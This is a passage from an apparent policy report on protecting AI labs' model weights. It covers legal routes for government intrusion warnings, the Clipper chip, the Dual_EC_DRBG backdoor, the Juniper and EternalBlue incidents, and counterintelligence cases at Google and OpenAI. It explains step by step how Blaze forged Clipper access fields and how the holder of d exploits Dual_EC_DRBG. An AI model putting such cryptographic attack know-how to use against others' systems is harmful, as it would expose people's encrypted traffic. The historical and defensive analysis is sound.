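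Privacy rules are therefore a small obstacle to a warning, and the agency's wish to protect its source is a bigger one. If the lab changes that one password an hour after the message, the hackers may guess that someone is reading their traffic. The two agencies can agree on a version of the warning that hides its source, such as an internet address and a date for the lab to look up in its logs. Agreeing on this takes time, during which the hackers are still inside the network.

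The public rules do not clearly oblige the government to warn the lab. A 2015 ODNI directive requires agencies that learn of an intended killing, kidnapping or serious injury to warn the target, but it does not cover theft. Executive Order 13636 of 2013 told agencies to produce unclassified reports that identify a targeted company and to get them to the company quickly, but also to take account of the need to protect sources.

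The FBI would normally deliver the warning, but this can go wrong in simple ways. In September 2015 an agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The call went to a help-desk contractor who was not sure the caller really worked for the FBI, and the hackers stayed for months. A lab can avoid this by agreeing on an FBI contact in advance and having a staff member with a security clearance who can hear the classified version.

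After the warning, the next steps depend mostly on the lab. With its permission, FBI specialists can copy the contents of its machines and look for the intruder. A provision of the 2001 Patriot Act also lets investigators watch an intruder's traffic live if the computer's owner authorises it, so long as they intercept only the intruder's communications. Without permission, the FBI would need a warrant or another court order. Courts can issue such warrants even when the owner is a victim. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI remove malicious software from hundreds of American email servers, and the FBI told many of the owners only afterwards.

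The NSA has no comparable route into a private network. Executive Order 12333 lets it lend the FBI equipment and experts, though the NSA's general counsel must approve each loan of experts. NSPM-12 lets the NSA's director work with the private sector on cybersecurity. NSA specialists can work on the lab's systems only if the lab invites them, and the lab can set the terms. Similarly, Google turned to the NSA in 2010 after Chinese hackers had broken into its network. According to the Washington Post's sources, the arrangement they were working out would not let the agency see users' searches or email.

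The lab's consent does not automatically cover its customers' conversations. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a covered provider from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions that include protecting the provider's own property. The lab could probably hand over what the intruder typed, but it would have much less reason to hand over a database of chats that the intruder only had access to.

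To share technical evidence, such as the addresses the hackers used and the files they left behind, the lab would rely on another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share such information with the government or with one another, provided that they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary. The same protection would let one lab warn a competitor about the same hackers with less concern about antitrust law.

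The 2015 law is about to lapse again. Its ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and gaps. A stopgap funding bill extended the law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter from 35 business groups asking for ten more years. The House version of the defence bill includes that extension, but the Senate version does not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. A lab could still share information during a gap, but its lawyers would want to review each disclosure first, while the intruder was still in the network.

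The law is least settled if the warning comes too late and the NSA later finds the lab's stolen weights on the server in Asia. The file is an American company's property, but it is also the best available evidence of what a foreign government can now do with AI. The minimisation rules deal mainly with messages and information about people, and they do not make clear whether the NSA could keep the file and run the model, or would have to delete its copy and tell the lab.

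## 1993 to 2017: the Clipper chip, Dual_EC_DRBG and hoarded software flaws

Surveillance law limits what the NSA may take from an American company, but it does little to ensure that the agency's technical advice is honest. The agency's advice on DES was mostly good. It pressed IBM to shorten the key, but the tables it helped with were sound. Its record from 1993 to 2017 is worse.

### The Clipper chip

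In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fits between a telephone and its handset and scrambles calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for the DES chip, called Clipper, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the government promised in return to buy a large number of the devices. A briefing to the White House from FBI director William Sessions (1993) gives the number as 9,000, at about $1,000 each.

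The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to offer the public strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key to encrypted messages. The manufacturer would give each chip its own secret "unit key". Two federal agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key, useless without the other half, and release it only to investigators with legal authority such as a court order.

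Two Clipper phones began a call by agreeing on a session key, a new key for that call only. The chip then sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

- 32 bits for the chip's serial number
- 80 bits for the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key
- 16 bits for a checksum, a short number that lets the receiving chip detect a false or damaged field

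The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. An investigator who had recorded the call would use the family key to read the serial number and send that number to the two agencies. Their halves combined to make the unit key, which decrypted the session key, and the session key decrypted the call.

The NSA also designed Skipjack, the cipher that scrambled the calls, and kept it secret. This time the stated reason was that anyone who knew the cipher could build a phone that used it without sending the access field. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study Skipjack. One was Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, and another worked for AT&T, which was selling the phone. After about five weeks, their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break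 the cipher by a shortcut. They wrote that they had no time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own, so they had concentrated on reviewing how the agency did its work and had added some tests.

The reviewers were right that the cipher was sound, but its security margin was thinner than the public could have guessed from their review. The NSA published Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Within about a week, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a version that lacked three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a basic way of combining bits (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). Three members of the team later found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

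According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST received 298 comments on the proposed standard from industry and individuals, and nearly all opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of the comments. NIST adopted the standard anyway, for voluntary use, and estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

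### How Matt Blaze got around the escrow

The plan depended on every phone sending a genuine access field, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed its check. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that the receiving chip could test only the field's 16-bit checksum. It could not confirm the sending chip's serial number or unit key because it had no copy of either.

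A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a field filled with random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheat can use his own chip to test random fields until one passes, before sending anything. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, tried this on a prototype computer card that contained a version of the chip. Each trial took 38 milliseconds, so a search took 42 minutes on average, and 60 cards searching in parallel would have cut that to less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. An investigator who opened the field would find a valid checksum but a meaningless serial number and key.

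Two people who both wanted to cheat did not need to search for a valid field. In the usual modes of encryption, the sender could leave out the field, and the receiver could have his own chip generate a new one and then feed it back into the same chip.

NIST's defence, which a network engineer circulated in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), was reasonable but incomplete. The attack did not expose anyone's messages, and the search took too long to be useful for telephone calls. Anyone determined to avoid a wiretap could more easily use a different product or encrypt twice. The designers had known about the weakness. Industry had wanted no checksum and accepted one only if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The serial number had to be long enough for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum.

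The NSA also treated Blaze well. It gave him the card, agreed that he could publish whatever he found, and reviewed his draft in what he called a spirit of openness and collegiality. The five reviewers had postponed their report on the access field. Blaze had no access to the classified design and needed only a sample of the hardware and permission to test it.

His attack embarrassed the government but probably did not kill the plan. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from both sides of the dispute in 2021. Most of those who named a main cause cited industry's fear of losing foreign sales. Companies led by Microsoft argued that customers abroad would not buy encryption to which Washington held the keys. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. Stewart Baker, the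 NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim, but "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, instead credited court rulings and public anger over privacy.

Cost was also a problem, because Clipper needed a special chip when software could encrypt for almost nothing. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper phone device, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The feared spread of unbreakable calls was slow. Blaze cites official figures showing that in 2010 police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it stopped them in none. Baker argues that strong encryption on ordinary devices has since made the problem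 real.

The secret cipher and the purchase deal with AT&T made people trust the government less, but the biggest obstacle to Clipper was its back door, which the government had announced at the start. Customers knew about it and did not buy the chip.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a generator with a hidden key

Jarvis and Martin suggest that the government may have put more into covert methods after losing the public argument. The best-documented example is a random number generator.

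Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. To make them, a computer collects a little real randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and stretches it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number called its state, which it uses to compute each output and then updates. Some outputs become secret keys. Others are sent unencrypted over the network, such as the random numbers that a web server sends at the start of a secure connection. An eavesdropper who can work out the state from a visible output can compute the secret keys that come next.

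Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in a standard that NIST issued in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, here a very large but finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together. A computer can compute sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

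The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R. When the state is s, the generator does two things:

- It outputs x(sQ), without the first 16 of its 256 bits.
- It replaces s with x(sP).

Some number d satisfies P = dQ. If someone picks the two points by a method that leaves no room for choice, nobody knows d. But a person who makes the points can choose d first and derive one point from the other. Anyone who knows d can then attack the generator as follows:

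1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. (It is a coincidence that this is also the number in Blaze's attack.) For the right guess, the curve's equation gives the full point sQ.
2. Multiply that point by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state. Predict the next output from it, and discard the guess if the prediction is wrong.

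Anyone who knows d, the secret number linking the points P and Q, can predict almost all later output from a single 30-byte output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve encryption itself. Only the party that holds d can therefore use the weakness, as long as it keeps d secret.

### From the drafting table to RSA's products

NIST published the standard under the names of two of its own staff, but the generator came from the NSA. In October 2004 one of the two, John Kelsey, asked Don Johnson, a contractor who had presented the generator in public, where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces his reply, which was that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Using the back door requires that private key. Johnson added that someone could instead generate Q by an open procedure,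 but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

Kelsey was poorly placed to object. In a draft passage on why the generator was secure, he wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked somebody who understood the attacks to save him. The NSA told the standards committee that it had made the points in a secure, classified way. NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could make their own points, but recommended against doing so. A product also had to use the NSA's points to get the government certification that federal buyers require.

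The generator had other faults that should have kept it out of the standard. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands showed that its output was measurably not random. NIST then published the final standard with the generator unchanged.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the attack at a cryptography conference. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, point out that the standard did not state how Q had been derived, and that some number must link it to P. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing the number. NIST told the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the generator in place. The lack of evidence meant little, because a well-kept copy of d would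 leave no trace. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page that accompanies the work of Bernstein and colleagues, someone had told the NSA about the back door by 2005.

NIST had also revised the standard in March 2007, five months before the talk. Under the 2006 version, a program could mix extra data such as the time of day into the state between outputs, and this often broke the back door by accident. The revision added an extra update of the state, which made the back door work again. The update's official purpose was to protect a past output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have done that without restoring the back door.

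By the end of 2007, public cryptographers considered the generator discredited. They did not know that RSA Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, had made it the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard internationally. The newspaper did not publish the memos. NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard but advised everyone to stop using the generator. RSA warned its customers a few days later, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default.

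RSA denied ever taking a contract with the intention of weakening its products. An earlier form of the company had helped lead the campaign against Clipper. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who examined the BSAFE library, accepts in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that RSA could have chosen the generator innocently, because it was a NIST standard. He and his colleagues also found that the Java version of BSAFE supported Extended Random, an unusual addition to web encryption that sends out more random data than a connection needs, which would make the back door easier to use.

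### How well it worked

George, the former NSA official, gave the agency's side in a May 2014 talk. He said the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, and that he expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own elliptic curve points and show that they could recover anything in real life, and that nobody had.

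His first argument is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, and researchers had already answered the second. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014) replaced the NSA's points in four encryption libraries with points for which they knew d. They then recovered the secret keys of secure web connections from the opening messages. On a small research cluster, the attack took at most about two and a half seconds against the C version of RSA's library and 64 minutes against the Java version. Against Microsoft's library it took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker had recorded. About 1,000 processors would have cut most of these times to less than a minute.

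Researchers found that Dual_EC_DRBG crashed in OpenSSL, a free cryptography library, because the generator failed its own self-test. The library had still passed government certification, and probably nobody had ever turned the generator on.

The study shows that whoever held d could read the traffic. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept d. The evidence that it did is the reported memos, the refusal to generate Q openly, the March 2007 revision and the payment. Each might have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers them all.

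NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft revision of the standard in April 2014. It also asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how it had come to trust the NSA so much. In July the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, rely more on open competitions, and make itself able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

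Each safeguard that might have caught the problem failed for a different reason. Outsiders could not test their suspicion because the origin of Q was secret. NIST could have tested it but lacked the expertise and deferred to the NSA. Because the NSA's payment to RSA was private, buyers of products that contained the generator did not know the agency had played a part in RSA's choice, and they had little reason to think the specialists' warnings concerned them.

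### Juniper: somebody changes the lock

A weakness that only the NSA can use is sometimes called "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". Dual_EC_DRBG seemed close to this because a rival could not calculate d, but a rival could exploit the generator without calculating it.

In 2008 Juniper Networks began using Dual_EC_DRBG in ScreenOS, the operating system of its firewalls, which encrypted traffic between a company's offices. Juniper used its own value of Q instead of the NSA's, and it said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone could see it. That should have made the back door useless. But because of a programming error, the second generator never ran, and the firewalls sent out raw output from the first.

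In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with another. The intruder presumably knew the d that went with the new point, and so could record customers' traffic and decrypt it. Nothing else in the generator changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the substitution. Juniper found it only in December 2015, along with a second back door. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* describes how the second one let anyone who knew a hidden password log in to the firewalls as an administrator. CIO reported that Juniper's first repair restored the earlier Q. The company later removed the generator.

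There is no good evidence that the NSA was the intruder. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had traced the change to hackers linked to the Chinese government. The NSA's own points were not in the product, and Juniper made the error that exposed the generator's output. But the NSA had promoted the generator for years, and the intruder needed only to swap a number in a mechanism that was already in place. US government offices were among the customers whose traffic was exposed. Reuters reported in 2020 that the NSA had told Senator Ron Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on such cases, and later said it could not find the report.

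### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA can also exploit flaws that others have left in software by mistake. Keeping such a flaw secret helps the agency gather intelligence, while telling the program's maker helps it protect the people who use the program.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers on a network. It let an attacker run programs on another machine without a password or a click from its user. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite.

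In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later, and on 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom of $300 or more, and copied itself to other machines. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The outbreak slowed when a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before it ran. The US government later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine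 that spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

Officials correctly argued that the criminals, not the NSA, had built the ransomware, and that a patch had been available for two months. The flaw had also given the agency intelligence it could not easily have obtained another way. But the NSA warned Microsoft only after the theft. If it had done so five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable by 2017.

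The strongest argument for keeping flaws secret is that rivals seldom find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied about 200 such flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. Other researchers that year put the rate at 15 to 20 percent for some widely used programs. A low rate makes it safer to keep a flaw, but it doesn't protect against theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers got theirs.

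### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

The government has a procedure for this choice, called the vulnerabilities equities process after the interests, or "equities", that different agencies have in a flaw. The process dates from 2010, but the public learned its details only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the documents. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a revised charter.

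Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw the public does not know about must submit it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other participants, and those with an interest have five business days to say whether they agree with the proposed decision. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a review board of ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department but also Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it would yield. If its members do not reach a consensus, the board can vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider at least once a year.

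The government says it usually discloses the flaws it reviews. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The ODNI's first public count, for 2023, was 39 disclosures. Neither figure shows how serious the withheld flaws were, and one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of minor ones that the agency reported.

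The charter also has a large gap, because agreements with foreign partners or contractors can keep a flaw out of the process. For example, an agency that buys a hacking tool may have promised the seller not to reveal how it works. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The process does include agencies with a stake in defence in the decision, which did not happen with Dual_EC_DRBG, but all the participants work for the government.

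### What this record predicts about guarding model weights

The NSA stood to benefit from weak security in each of these cases because its foreign targets used, or might have used, the same products. It gains nothing from the theft of an American lab's weights, so these cases give little reason to expect it to sabotage its advice on how to isolate the computers that hold the weights, limit staff access or monitor outgoing traffic.

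The record gives labs more reason to be careful about the ordinary products they use around those computers. A lab's firewalls, operating systems and servers often come from the same manufacturers that supply foreign ministries, and the agency may know of a flaw in one of them that the government has decided to keep secret. If a company had asked the NSA in 2014 how to secure its Windows computers, the agency would presumably not have mentioned EternalBlue. A lab can act on the agency's warnings, but it should not treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a product is safe.

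The charter partly remedies this by letting the government pass on a protective measure without revealing the flaw behind it. An NSA adviser might tell a lab to turn off a feature and decline to explain. Following that advice is usually worthwhile, since turning off a feature rarely opens a new hole and the lab can test the result. An unexplained cipher, constant or piece of software is riskier, because the weakness could be inside it. A lab would be wise to refuse any of these unless outside experts can check how the agency chose it, and to disclose any payment that comes with it.

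The NSA has an interest in reading foreign customers' conversations with a chatbot, so its advice on encrypting those conversations deserves the same outside review as a proposed standard.

The other risk is that an agency loses control of its secrets, whatever its motives. The NSA meant to keep EternalBlue to itself and lost it. Agency staff testing a lab's defences would need to record the weaknesses they find, and those records would be as valuable to a foreign service as a hacking tool. The lab can reduce this risk by having the testers work on its machines and leave their notes there.

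## 2018 to 2026: counterintelligence services warn technology companies about China

The NSA had a conflict of interest when it gave advice on ciphers and software, because it wanted to read some of the traffic it was helping to protect. Counterintelligence officers do not have that conflict when they warn a company that Chinese spies are after its technology, and from 2018 they gave that warning often. Critics asked who would fall under suspicion as a result, and whether companies could act on the warnings.

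### From classified briefings to posters

In October 2018, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats and other senior officials began giving classified briefings on China to technology companies, investors and universities. Three members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Richard Burr, Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, helped arrange the briefings, which the Financial Times disclosed in May 2019. Officials rarely show classified material to people without a clearance, and presumably they hoped that specifics would persuade executives who had already heard the general warning. But the executives could not repeat those specifics to the engineers who would have to act on them.

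The National Counterintelligence and Security Center handled the public warnings. Its "Know the Risk, Raise Your Shield" campaign of January 2019 gave companies videos, posters and leaflets about fake emails, foreign travel and approaches on social media. In 2020 the centre and the FBI released a short film, *The Nevernight Connection*, about a former official whom a Chinese service recruits through a professional networking site. In October 2021 the centre narrowed its outreach to five fields, including AI.

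### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran a campaign of prosecutions alongside the warnings. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018 and told prosecutors to prioritize cases of trade secret theft for China's benefit.

One case the department counted as a success shows what the FBI can add to a company's own defences. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in Nanjing and then pressed him for details of GE's fan blades. The FBI knew about Xu and told GE. With the company's help, the engineer kept talking to Xu and sent him documents that GE had cleared. In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. Belgian police arrested him there, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. GE could not have done this alone, because it did not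 know who Xu was.

Few of the other China Initiative cases were like this one. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the later defendants were academics whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese affiliations on grant forms.

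Some of those cases collapsed. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with concealing a post at a Chinese university from NASA. An FBI agent admitted at trial that he had given false information about Hu. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Four months later the department dropped its case against Gang Chen of MIT, after officials at the agency that funded him said its forms had not required him to disclose the ties in question.

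Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign of bias by prosecutors, but that the programme had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The cases continued under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to revive the initiative, but the Senate did not take it up.

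### Five security chiefs in Palo Alto

In October 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, brought his counterparts from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to Palo Alto, California. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the heads of their domestic security services had never appeared together in public before. According to *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, all five countries were seeing "a sharp rise in aggressive attempts by other states to steal competitive advantage".

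The chiefs announced five principles for technology companies, under the name Secure Innovation. These are the principles, each with an example of the advice that goes with it:

- **Know the threats.** Work out which parts of the technology a foreign state or a competitor would most want, and how they might get them.
- **Secure your business environment.** Make one person at board level responsible for security.
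- **Secure your products.** Build security in from the design stage, and manage intellectual property as an asset that someone may try to steal.
- **Secure your partnerships.** Check who stands behind an investor, supplier or research partner before sharing data with them.
- **Secure your growth.** Screen new staff, and look at local laws and export controls before entering a new market.

Each country wrote its own guidance from these principles, according to *Secure Innovation*, from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS). The partners launched a shared campaign in October 2024. ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) describes it as a way to protect emerging technology companies, particularly from states, while the Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) also names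 researchers and investors. Investors matter because a foreign state that buys a stake in a start-up may see its technology without breaking any law. In June 2026 the alliance issued a statement on attacks that use AI.

### How counterintelligence works inside an AI company

The guidance is for companies that may have a dozen staff and no security department. A frontier AI lab has thousands of employees and secrets that several governments want, so it needs security closer to that of a defence contractor.

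Threat briefings come from the FBI or specialist firms. A useful briefing describes the methods a particular intelligence service is using, such as having a recruiter offer engineers a fee for a written "consultation" and ask for a little more each time.

**Staff vetting** starts with identity, degrees and past employers. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and others were screening recruits more strictly because of Chinese espionage. Under American law, an employer needs the applicant's written consent to buy a background report, generally cannot use a lie detector, and cannot reject someone because of national origin. Under export controls, however, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export and require a licence. A lab may therefore have to keep an engineer away from certain documents because of citizenship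 while treating the same engineer like everyone else in hiring and promotion.

A lab has no general right to ask the FBI which of its applicants have met foreign intelligence officers. Congress has made exceptions for a few industries, such as nuclear power, where plants must send workers' fingerprints to the FBI. But a fingerprint check finds criminal records, so it would miss a recruited agent who has none. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, offers labs help with vetting.

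Travel advice matters most for staff who visit family or attend conferences in China. Security teams usually tell them to take a spare laptop with no company data and to report any unusual interest in their work. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, so an official who seems friendly at first can later insist on help, and the employee may have relatives who will still be in China after the trip.

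Insider monitoring looks for behaviour that does not fit a person's job, such as bulk downloads or logins at odd hours. Even a very good system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff and one of them is a thief. A tool that always catches the thief but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will also flag about 40 innocent people, so each person flagged has roughly a 1 in 41 chance of being guilty. Investigators therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to look further. If they add nationality as a reason for suspicion, most of the extra people they question will also be innocent, and will know they were questioned because of their nationality.

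Companies choose whether to report a suspected theft to the FBI, which has a coordinator for private companies in every field office. A company that reports gets help from investigators who can search homes and trace money, but it loses control of the timing and publicity. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors must show that the company took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which means describing its security in court.

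### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. In the spring of 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages over a year. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that more than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets. Those pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. A rival with those files would know a good deal about how to build the computer that trains a frontier model, but would not have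 the model itself.

Meanwhile, Ding was preparing to leave Google. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's.

Google's monitoring did not stop the uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed some of the later uploads in December 2023, questioned Ding, and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the files. After he resigned that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' event in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home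 in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

Prosecutors brought seven charges of trade-secret theft and, from February 2025, seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Both are offences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit and knew that the theft would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that it controls. Each count of theft carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and each count of economic espionage carries a maximum of 15.

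In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

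Prosecutors told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023. The problem was that most of their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies, including his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came from the last months of 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, they argued that his download of the files to his own computer that December continued the same crime, but Chhabria answered that they had not presented that theory to the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Wire China noted that prosecutors had offered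 no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anyone.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. For comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, received 46 months after transferring more than 3,600 files and pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice. Some of his employer's technology was for detecting missile launches.

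Both sides have appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus that had funded it, and on three related firms. Sanctions do not require proof to a jury, so the department could act even though the government's case had only partly held up in court. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports China's reply that its progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

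Ding seems to have taken his employer's work to start his own company. Counterintelligence officers have reason to care, because the Chinese state could obtain any technology that reaches a Chinese company. But a lab that watches only for recruited agents will miss people like Ding, and a prosecutor who treats all of them as agents may lose in court.

### A recorder in the conference room

The most serious public case at an AI lab so far began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Executives often met in the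 room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings. Cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates.

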